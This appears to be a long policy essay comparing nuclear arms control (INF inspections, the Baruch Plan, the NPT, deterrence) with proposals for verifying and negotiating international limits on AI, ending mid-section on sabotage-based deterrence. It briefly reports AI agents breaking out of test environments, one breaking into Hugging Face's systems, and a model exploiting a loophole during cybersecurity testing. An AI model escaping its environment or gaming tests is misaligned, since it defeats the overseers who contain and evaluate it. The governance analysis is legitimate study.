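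Up to 30 Americans lived outside a factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, to make sure that no new banned missiles appeared. The factory had once assembled SS-20s and now assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty allowed. According to Lajoie, the second stage of the SS-25 was within six inches of being identical to that of the SS-20. Sensors in the ground raised an alarm when a vehicle left, an infrared device recorded the outline of its cargo, and inspectors measured the rail cars. The inspectors could look inside a canister eight times a year. They were also about to install an X-ray machine to detect any SS-20 hidden inside a casing made to look like an SS-25. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket plant in Magna, Utah.

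The two sides used satellites to verify the rest. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* mentions that they also agreed to open the roofs of shelters for mobile long-range missiles.

Inspections under the INF Treaty stopped after 13 years (Arms Control Association, *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections*, 2001). The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, tentatively concludes that American monitoring, by then mostly remote, had been adequate. American intelligence had found the violation, but the treaty ended because the two governments could not resolve their dispute over it.

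### Two conditions the treaty needed

Inspectors had to tell banned missiles from permitted ones. The SS-20 and SS-25 looked almost the same in their canisters, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons they gave off. The treaty's wording also made the job easier. It banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones, so inspectors did not have to find out which kind of warhead a missile carried. And because the ban covered the whole class, a single SS-20 found after 1991 would have been a violation.

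Inspections also had to avoid exposing most other secrets. The Soviets had refused inspections under the SALT I agreements of 1972 for fear of espionage. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could visit only listed sites, always with escorts, and the monitors at Votkinsk stayed outside the plant. At Magna, the Americans put a double fence around the part of the complex that had made Pershing motors, so the Soviets would not need to check the rest. Some secrets still came out. Lajoie admitted that his staff were "poking around a Soviet ICBM" to verify a treaty about shorter-range missiles.

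During the same period, the two governments failed to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have shown what each spacecraft was for, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that they could reveal too much about other American activities in space. Politics also mattered, since Reagan wanted to develop missile defences in space. But the contrast with the INF Treaty suggests that an agreement is very hard to reach when both conditions are missing.

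Limits on a technology may sometimes be verifiable if either its peaceful and military uses are easy to tell apart or inspections reveal little else about a country. Peaceful and military uranium enrichment are hard to tell apart, but IAEA inspectors at an enrichment plant learn little about a country's army or its other industries, so governments can tolerate close inspection.

### Telling AI systems apart

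AI resembles satellites more than missiles. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, uses the INF Treaty as a case study and considers how easily an outsider could tell civilian AI from military AI. Scholars of arms control call this distinguishability. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, rates it separately for each part of an AI system:

| Part of the system | Distinguishability, according to Hickey | Main reason |
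|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Very low | The methods are widely useful, and developers keep the details secret |
| Training data | Low | Most of it is general, though the data for later specialised training reveals more |
| Chips | Low to medium | Many industries use them, but large clusters are visible |
| Software built on the model | Medium | The same product can serve a company or an army |
| Weapons and other hardware | High | They are specialised, and outsiders can observe tests and deployment |

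The more general a model is, the harder it is for other countries to tell what it will be used for. Hickey's example of a narrow system is Aegis, an American missile defence that could stop short- and medium-range missiles but not long-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed an American plan to use it, because it posed little threat to Russia's missiles. A general-purpose model offers no such reassurance, since one that helps doctors diagnose patients can, with a little extra training, help battlefield medics decide whom to treat first.

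Hickey also suggests looking at the ratio of military gains to the civilian gains that produce them. If a 10% improvement in civilian models raises military capability by 10%, the ratio is one, and rivals have reason to treat every civilian advance as a military one. In 2024 he thought the ratio was low, because models were too unreliable for most military work. It has probably risen as models have become more reliable. Fujimoto and Benz list partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies, and expect frontier models to augment existing military tools.

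A treaty could avoid the problem by banning every training run above a certain size, whatever the model's purpose, just as the INF Treaty banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones. But this would sacrifice much more than the INF Treaty did, because it would also stop the use of large models in medicine and business, while nobody had a civilian use for an SS-20.

Software is also hard to verify because it can change as soon as the inspector leaves. An inspector can compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing fingerprints can confirm that two copies are identical, but not which model a drone will run next week. Hickey thinks it would be hard to confirm that a weapon consistently uses a particular model. Inspectors who watch a rocket motor being crushed can be sure it will not fly again, but watching a company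 delete a model's weights would prove little because the company may have another copy.

### What inspectors would learn

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines the problem of secrecy through a hypothetical agreement that would require the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size on covered chips and let monitors follow it. To check the size of a run, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what data passes between them. These records would also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a company organises its most valuable process. A rival could keep the records and use better AI to learn more from them later.

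Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. A government that fears spying will release less information, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He compares this with the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept rather than findings from seismology.

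This is why Daley thinks better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach. A sensor that reveals more about cheating may also reveal more information unrelated to it.

### Baker's case for checking chips

Baker draws a more hopeful conclusion from nuclear history. He considers only rules on training large models with thousands of specialised chips. Manufacturers would build a tamper-evident log into each chip. Baker relies on a scheme by Yonadav Shavit in which a chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips and check that the declared runs accounted for the fingerprints.

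Inspectors would also have to confirm that the chips were where their owners said they were. Baker would adapt the methods that nuclear inspectors use to check accounts of uranium and plutonium, such as serial numbers, seals and random visits.

Under the plan, inspectors would only need to know whether a chip had been used in a training run that broke the rules, not whether a model was civilian or military. One of Baker's examples is a rule that developers must stop training a model if it reaches a certain score on an agreed test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

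Baker then considers the objections that governments would probably raise, and asks whether any successful nuclear agreement overcame one at least as serious. One objection is secrecy. Governments may not want to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all of them have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Companies may not want inspectors near their technology, but countries have allowed cameras and inspectors near secret centrifuge designs. Under New START, Americans and Russians opened the front ends of their missiles so that inspectors could count the warheads, with soft covers over the warheads to hide their design.

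Baker also finds nuclear precedents for the other objections. By his rough calculation, inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. Manufacturing the chips and running the checks would add to this, but he thinks research could reduce those costs. AI inspection lacks legal powers and precedents, but nuclear inspection also began without them. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before they agreed to inspect long-range ones.

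For this to work, engineers have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing what companies do with them. Governments also have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can extend quickly when the political opportunity comes. If both happen, Baker argues, the main foreseeable problems of checking AI training would be no worse than those nuclear agreements have already handled.

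Nuclear verification's good record is only modest evidence that it works, because few governments have tried to cheat it. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind, whether for non-proliferation, arms limits or test bans. But Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the IAEA's Additional Protocol, and neither superpower is thought to have secretly kept far more long-range weapons than its treaties allowed.

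His argument is convincing against the claim that governments would never accept inspections as intrusive as AI would require, but less convincing as a prediction that an AI agreement would work. He matches each difficulty with a nuclear precedent, but no nuclear agreement faced all the difficulties at once, and Daley argues that they reinforce one another. The plan also leaves out much of what worries people about AI. Logs of training runs would not show how an army uses a finished model, and chips already in use would need a different kind of check.

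### Sending auditors into AI companies

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support work on the tools needed to slow the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their statement. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety argue that governments could verify a slowdown without waiting for new technology. They propose what they call whole-lab inspection.

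The United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter the buildings, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Companies already keep many of these records for their own purposes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search them for possible violations and then investigate in person.

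This would allow much finer rules than a limit on computing power. To prevent AI systems from designing their successors without human supervision, inspectors could check whether the jobs using the most chips were research into more capable models. They could limit how long AI agents work alone. They could also measure how much a model improved in the later stages of training and block its release if it improved too much.

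In a whole-lab inspection, a specialist who reads a team's messages and code can often tell safety research from an attempt to build a more powerful model, which no sensor can do. Choussat and Khoja propose finding hidden projects by cross-checking chip makers' records, companies' declarations, satellite images and electricity use.

Some proposals for verifying limits on AI make little attempt to protect secrets, on the grounds that AI companies cannot keep them from a determined government anyway. Employees change jobs, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks. By this reasoning, official access would reveal little that such a government could not already learn.

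That is the weakest part of the proposal. Stealing some secrets takes time and may fail, whereas inspectors would see nearly everything at once. They might also notice weaknesses that their government could use for sabotage. The AI Frontiers article cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases, but those inspectors were escorted and the warheads were covered. A closer equivalent would have been letting Americans into the Votkinsk plant to read the engineers' letters.

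Choussat and Khoja may still be right that the main obstacle is political. Two governments that feared AI enough might accept losing secrets. Better verification technology would then matter mainly because it would let less fearful governments reach an agreement.

### What researchers have demonstrated

Researchers are developing ways to check that a company is running the model it claims to run. Full cryptographic proofs can do this, but they take hundreds of seconds per question for models with billions of weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation. The company first commits to a record of the calculation behind an answer by combining fingerprints of all the steps into one short string. The company cannot alter a step afterwards without changing the string. The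 customer then picks random paths through the calculation, from the answer back to the question, and the company reveals only the steps on those paths.

A small random sample can be enough to detect false records. Suppose that 5% of the entries in a record are false. The chance that 60 independent checks all miss them is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The IAEA uses the same reasoning when it samples containers of nuclear material, and it aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

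The method assumes that different models leave clearly different traces, so a slightly modified model might pass. It also applies only to answers that the company admits its model gave. It could help detect software that changes after an inspection, but not a secret model running on other chips.

Another proposal resembles the monitoring at the Votkinsk factory gate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would tap an AI cluster's network connections and record the traffic, so that inspectors could check it later in a way both sides trust. So far the device is only a schematic design.

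## The Baruch Plan, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a global bargain on AI

Monitoring devices and inspectors are useful only once governments have agreed on limits to check. Governments have twice tried to negotiate a worldwide bargain on nuclear technology. The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed within months, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and includes nearly every country. People who want a similar bargain on AI usually cite the NPT, but some of their plans have as much in common with the Baruch Plan as with the NPT.

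### From the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, his deputy, chaired it with David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. A group of consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted its report.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, finished in March, rejected letting countries run their own dangerous plants under international inspection. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) quotes its conclusion that such a system offered "no prospect of security", mainly because of national rivalry. Oppenheimer's group wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, though governments could still operate power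 stations. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, so nobody would have to judge intentions. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present American policy at the United Nations, largely because Congress found him acceptable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study these years for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They record that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He left mining and refining to private companies, proposed abolishing the Security Council veto on atomic matters, and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. He also insisted on starting with a survey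 of Soviet raw materials.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days with a rival plan. Each government wanted the other to make the dangerous concession first.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end | Within three months |
| Who controls the technology | An international authority that owns or manages dangerous plants | Each country, with two UN committees to share information and oversee the agreement |
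| Who punishes violators | The Security Council, with no veto | Each country under its own law, with the veto intact |

In December 1946, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice defeated the plan. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

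Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of how far its research had got, and of how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States held a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to reveal both its secrets before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked out after the survey with valuable intelligence, having given up almost nothing.

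The survey would also have revealed targets for American bombers. The Soviets also distrusted the body that would run the system, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to control any international authority in practice. Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought hardly mattered. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the UN would collapse, and the other powers could go to war without a vote.

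A fairer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945, did not seem to fear an arms race, and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. American support was also shallow. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to catch up, though they took only four. Officials who believed him had little reason to trade away the American monopoly. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

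CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* calls the Baruch Plan, the American offer of 1946, "unprecedented and noble". It was certainly unprecedented, since no government had offered to hand such a weapon to an international body. But even a Soviet leader who wanted a deal would have had good reason to refuse those terms. The order of concessions is therefore worth getting right for AI, although we can't know from the Baruch Plan whether a better order would have been enough to secure a deal.

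### The same objection in Beijing

The Baruch Plan is a useful warning for AI only if a country that is behind in AI shares the Soviet Union's reason for refusing, which was that the deal would lock in an American lead. Chinese state media gave that reason in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of frontier AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared it to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

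Chinese state newspapers would probably attack almost any proposal from American companies, so their editorials are weak evidence of what the government would accept in private. But the complaint also comes from outside China. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but objects to using it as a pretext for entrenching American companies.

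Whether the complaint is fair depends on the terms. If governments agree on a ceiling that the best American models have passed but the best Chinese models have not, and American companies may keep what they have, the agreement makes their lead permanent, which is the Baruch Plan's flaw. A ceiling above every existing model avoids this, because the leading company reaches it first and has to wait while its rivals catch up, but it also allows more dangerous models.

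Disclosure raises the same difficulty. If China had to list its chips and data centres before the United States relaxed any export controls, it would give up information before getting anything in return. The two countries could instead exchange lists, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty, and the United States could relax specific controls as inspectors confirmed specific parts of China's list.

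China has more to bargain with than the Soviet Union had in 1946, because it already has advanced AI and the Soviet Union did not yet have a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that knowledge of AI is more public and international than knowledge of the bomb was, and that the great powers know more about each other today. An even exchange should therefore be easier to design.

### What the NPT exchanges

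The NPT divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections.

In return, those countries have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members able to help them with it have promised to do so. They also get a commitment from all the treaty's members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race.

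The disarmament promise is much vaguer than the promise not to build a bomb, with no deadline, no inspectors and no definition of good faith. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons. The peaceful benefits have also been uneven, since only about 30 countries run nuclear power stations.

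The early treaty was also full of gaps, and Asterisk compares it to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa did not join at first either, and some of them had active weapons programmes. The treaty initially ran for 25 years, and its members made it permanent only in 1995. An AI treaty with many gaps in its first decade would therefore be doing no worse than the NPT did.

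### Why the superpowers wanted it

In the early 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built one. The prospect alarmed both Moscow and Washington, and they formed what Asterisk describes as a tacit partnership. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965, and in August 1967 the two governments put forward identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

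Boudreaux and colleagues argue in *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (RAND, 2025) that mutual vulnerability came before agreement. The dates are consistent with this. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and no agreement was possible. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other, and the Cuban missile crisis had shown how easily that might happen.

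Emery-Xu and colleagues offer an explanation that relies less on fear. Non-proliferation suits great powers because it preserves their advantage over other countries, whereas arms control limits the great powers themselves. Cheating on non-proliferation also matters less to them, because the tenth country to get the bomb changes the balance of power far less than the first did.

Both explanations are plausible, and the NPT does not show which is right, because vulnerability and self-interest were both present when the superpowers wrote it. If a bargain on AI requires vulnerability, it may have to wait until the American and Chinese governments both believe that advanced AI could destroy them. If self-interest is enough, they could agree now to keep the most dangerous systems away from everyone else.

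In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby suggests that a somewhat stronger China might even be stabilising, since the only country to use atomic bombs did so while it had a monopoly on them. This is a reasonable point about deliberate attacks, but it is less reassuring about accidents, because a second developer at the frontier adds another place where people could lose control of a model.

The superpowers had another advantage that AI powers may lack. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back, each extra warhead adds little. This made it easier for Washington and Moscow to limit their own arsenals, and those limits supported the NPT. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being worth having. If there isn't one, restricting advanced AI to two or three countries would reduce the number of competitors, but each would still have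 a reason to take risks to get ahead.

The superpowers also backed the treaty with security guarantees and threats, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think it worked because the great powers made it central to their foreign policy. Without that effort, such agreements tend to weaken. After the Cold War, for example, exporters wanted to sell and the threat seemed to have passed, so a weaker arrangement replaced the strict committee through which the United States and its allies had kept technology from the Soviet bloc.

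### Three versions for AI

Researchers have proposed several bargains on the NPT's model. The best known is probably *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), whose title echoes Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and prevent non-members from undercutting them. The United States and its allies could enforce this because they account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

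Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrows a single clause from the NPT. Article III forbids members to export nuclear material to non-nuclear states unless it is under IAEA safeguards. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large numbers of advanced AI chips to any country that had failed to meet the standards of an international AI agency. He would begin with a registry of chips, then add audits and hardware security features, and only later withhold chips from countries that refused to join. The rules would cover only the most advanced AI chips, roughly one in every 400,000 chips.

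Emery-Xu and colleagues call their version NPT+. It would confine the most advanced AI to a few great powers, set norms for how they use it, and compensate everyone else.

| Proposal | What members give | What members receive |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Safety regulation at home and help in stopping the spread of high-risk AI | Cheap access to models, computing capacity, training or cash, mainly for poorer countries |
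| NPT+ | Great powers follow norms of use; other countries go without the most advanced AI | Economic compensation and access to models that stay on the developers' servers |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Certified rules for frontier AI and tracking of advanced chips | Large imports of the best chips |

The United States wrote the NPT with its main rival, whereas the plans by O'Keefe and Belfield both start with the United States and its allies. O'Keefe says that his plan might at first resemble the Cold War export committee, and leaves open whether non-democracies could join. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin without China, but points out that China would at least gain a route to the chips that export controls now deny it. That improves on the controls alone, but China would be joining a system that its rivals had designed and could switch off, which was much of the Soviet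 objection in 1946.

NPT+ is closer to the original because it could include China as a founding member and would leave the great powers free to develop AI. That makes it easier to negotiate, but it would do little about risks from the leading companies' own research. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The major powers gave up biological weapons when they had nuclear ones, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when missile defence began to look workable. The INF Treaty fits the pattern, since both sides kept other missiles that could reach the same targets.

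An AI club would also need a rule for membership. The NPT could use a date because, as Horowitz and Kahn argued in AI Frontiers, a country either has the bomb or does not. No single event marks when a country becomes an AI power, so negotiators would have to draw a line on a continuous scale, and every country just below it would have a reason to dispute it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore think governments should reconsider the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of an international monopoly. If one organisation did all frontier development, inspectors would need to know less about what everyone else was doing. But the safeguard of spreading plants among countries would not carry over well to AI, because a government that seized a data centre with a copy of the model's weights would get the whole model, whereas seizing an enrichment plant on its territory would get it only that plant.

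### What countries without frontier AI would give up and get

Under any of these plans, a middle-income country with no company that can train a frontier model would promise not to train one without permission. Belfield expects such training to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, so the country would give up very little, and others would gain little from its promise.

Other concessions would matter more. A country might have to stop hosting data centres for companies that want to avoid regulation elsewhere. This would be a serious sacrifice for states like the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips. And if the purpose is to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and terrorists, the country would also have to control what people do with open-weight models they have already downloaded, which hardly any government knows how to do.

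Open-weight models also reduce what a country gains by joining a global bargain. If the best of them are six months behind the best restricted models, a country that refuses to sign can wait six months and get, for free, a model similar to the one that signatories get today on conditions. Civilian nuclear power never had a free alternative like this, because a reactor needs new fuel every year or two and somebody has to supply it.

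A government may even prefer the downloaded model, because no foreign company can withdraw it and the government's own engineers can modify it. Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly by arguing that security teams can inspect them and adapt them for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A bargain that offers only access to American servers would have to compete with these advantages.

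Computing power is a better offer, because a country needs chips to run even a free model for millions of people. O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes dedicated capacity for running models, help in adapting models to local needs, and cash. But he warns that a country might take chips or weights and then leave the agreement. Members can safely give help that they can later withdraw, but this leaves the recipient dependent on them. The recipient would find help that can't be withdrawn more attractive, but members would find it hard to use as leverage.

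Belfield answers that chips go out of date. A country that left the bargain would keep its old chips but fall behind within a few years, whereas plutonium stays usable in weapons for decades. This argument works if members are worried about a country competing at the frontier, but not if old chips are enough to run a dangerous model, which progress in algorithms makes more likely every year. Belfield accepts that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for his plans. He also wrote that most assessments found chip smuggling small and insignificant, but later estimates of large-scale smuggling into China make that view hard to maintain.

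A more durable offer might be help defending hospitals, banks and power grids against attackers who use AI, which could be the AI equivalent of a security guarantee. Open-weight models would make this help more valuable, because attackers can use them too. The help would also be useful to countries that never intend to train their own models.

A global bargain on AI would not work for long if a major developer outside it kept publishing the weights of comparable models. France and China could stay out of the NPT for two decades without wrecking it, because a supplier outside the treaty still had to deliver physical material to one customer at a time. Published weights are available to everyone at once, so an AI bargain would need to include the main publishers of open-weight models from the start, and many of them are Chinese.

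### No Hiroshima for AI

The atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Less than six months later, the UN General Assembly set up the Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution. Zaidi and Dafoe think the shock of the bomb, the recent war, the founding of the UN and campaigning by scientists all helped make radical plans respectable.

AI has had no such event. LaRoche and Panda say in their Minval essay that it has not had the moment when fear turns into political action, and that the world cannot afford to wait for one. The incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 alarmed specialists, especially the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But people need an explanation of why it matters that a program left its test environment, whereas anyone can understand a photograph of a ruined city. Some will also reasonably wonder whether the test was just badly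 secured.

A disaster would not necessarily produce a treaty. Hiroshima showed that the bomb was both dangerous and worth having, and Stalin responded by speeding up his own programme. The shock also led the American public to believe, wrongly, that the bomb depended on a single secret the country could keep. The Baruch Plan failed in the year after Hiroshima, and the NPT took another two decades.

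Something like Stalin's reaction is possible with AI. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that Americans were discussing. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks". Xu acknowledged the need for balance, but his remark shows how a warning from the leader can encourage a follower to go faster.

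Governments have occasionally acted before a disaster. In 1967 they banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had put one there. But Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that military planners did not expect such weapons to be much use, so governments gave up little by banning them. Advanced AI, by contrast, is widely expected to be very useful.

### Signs of agreement between Washington and Beijing

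If no disaster persuades everyone at once, governments will have to agree on the danger of AI using weaker evidence. There are more signs of such agreement than there were two years ago.

Some of the evidence comes from Chinese companies. The Korea Times reports that Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment during cybersecurity testing. A DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's chief executive, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". In September 2026 China released a new version of its AI safety framework, which warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI that could exceed human control.

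The most striking statement came in November from *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Soviet policy in 1946 included no comparable warning.

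However, the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slower development. Some Chinese readers take the key phrase more loosely, to mean a burst of intelligence. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously but not AI far beyond it, which would make the worst scenarios seem remote to them. Some are also pursuing the process that *Qiushi* warns about. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, for example, wants its next model to train itself entirely.

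Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently. These differences affect which agreements each side would sign. Anthropic wants independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed this. It relies on legal duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing. Two governments could therefore fear the same outcome and still disagree about whether to allow foreign monitors into their AI companies.

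On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's published account of the meeting gives little more detail. Washington and Moscow needed about two years of talks in Geneva to turn a shared worry into identical drafts of the NPT, and by then they had already agreed on whom they wanted to keep from getting nuclear weapons.

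## Nuclear deterrence and deterrence by sabotage of AI projects

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty may still be able to deter each other by threatening harm severe enough that a rival decides not to act. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War, and some researchers think threats of sabotage could similarly restrain a race to superintelligence.

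### How mutual assured destruction works

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise nuclear attack. In the mid-1960s, McNamara's Pentagon judged that it could deter the Soviet Union if it could kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

To make that threat, a country needs weapons that will survive the attack, which strategists call a secure second strike. Missile submarines are the best example, because an attacker that destroys every airfield and missile silo but cannot find the submarines will still lose its cities.

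The victim also has to know that an attack has happened and who launched it. Nuclear explosions are unmistakable, and satellites and radar can trace a missile to its launch site. The victim can then retaliate, even if it knew nothing about the rival's research beforehand.

Research mattered in the long run, because a good enough missile defence might have let one side attack and escape retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But a national missile defence takes years to build and test, so the other side would have had time to notice.

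A second-strike capability also gives leaders time to check an alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, which had been triggered by sunlight reflecting off clouds. A government that is confident its weapons will survive an attack can wait for more information, although leaders in a panic might not.

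### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper describes a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

They reason that a country with sole control of a superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that overwhelm everyone else's, perhaps even nuclear forces. If the country lost control of it, everyone else would also be in danger. Other powers would therefore disable the project before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none will make an open bid for dominance.

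The sabotage would escalate in stages, from covert interference to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They want rivals to discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, and to add inspections over time. The original proposal also recommended building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

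Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) differs from mutual assured destruction (MAD) mainly in timing, because a country stops a rival's AI project before it succeeds instead of punishing an attack after it happens. Strategists call this kind of prevention deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this distinction and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

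The two doctrines also depend on different vulnerabilities. MAD worked because cities were exposed to attack while the weapons needed to retaliate were protected. MAIM works only if AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage, because rivals can't deter a project by threatening sabotage they are unable to carry out.

Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes have a mixed record. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites only in countries that had no bomb. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered destroying China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow about helping. They decided against it, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would be riskier, because both countries have nuclear weapons.

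### How reliable the sabotage has to be

Suppose a state gains B if its project succeeds and loses C if a rival detects and disables it, which happens with probability q. On average, trying is worth (1 − q)B − qC, and not trying is worth zero. The threat deters the state when trying is worth less than nothing:

> qC > (1 − q)B, which is the same as q > B ÷ (B + C)

With B = 10 and C = 5, q must exceed 10 ÷ 15, or two thirds.

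To disable a project, the rival has to notice it, decide in time that it is dangerous enough to attack, and then succeed in stopping it. q is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each conditional on the earlier ones having succeeded. The figures below are invented, but they show how quickly the threat can weaken.

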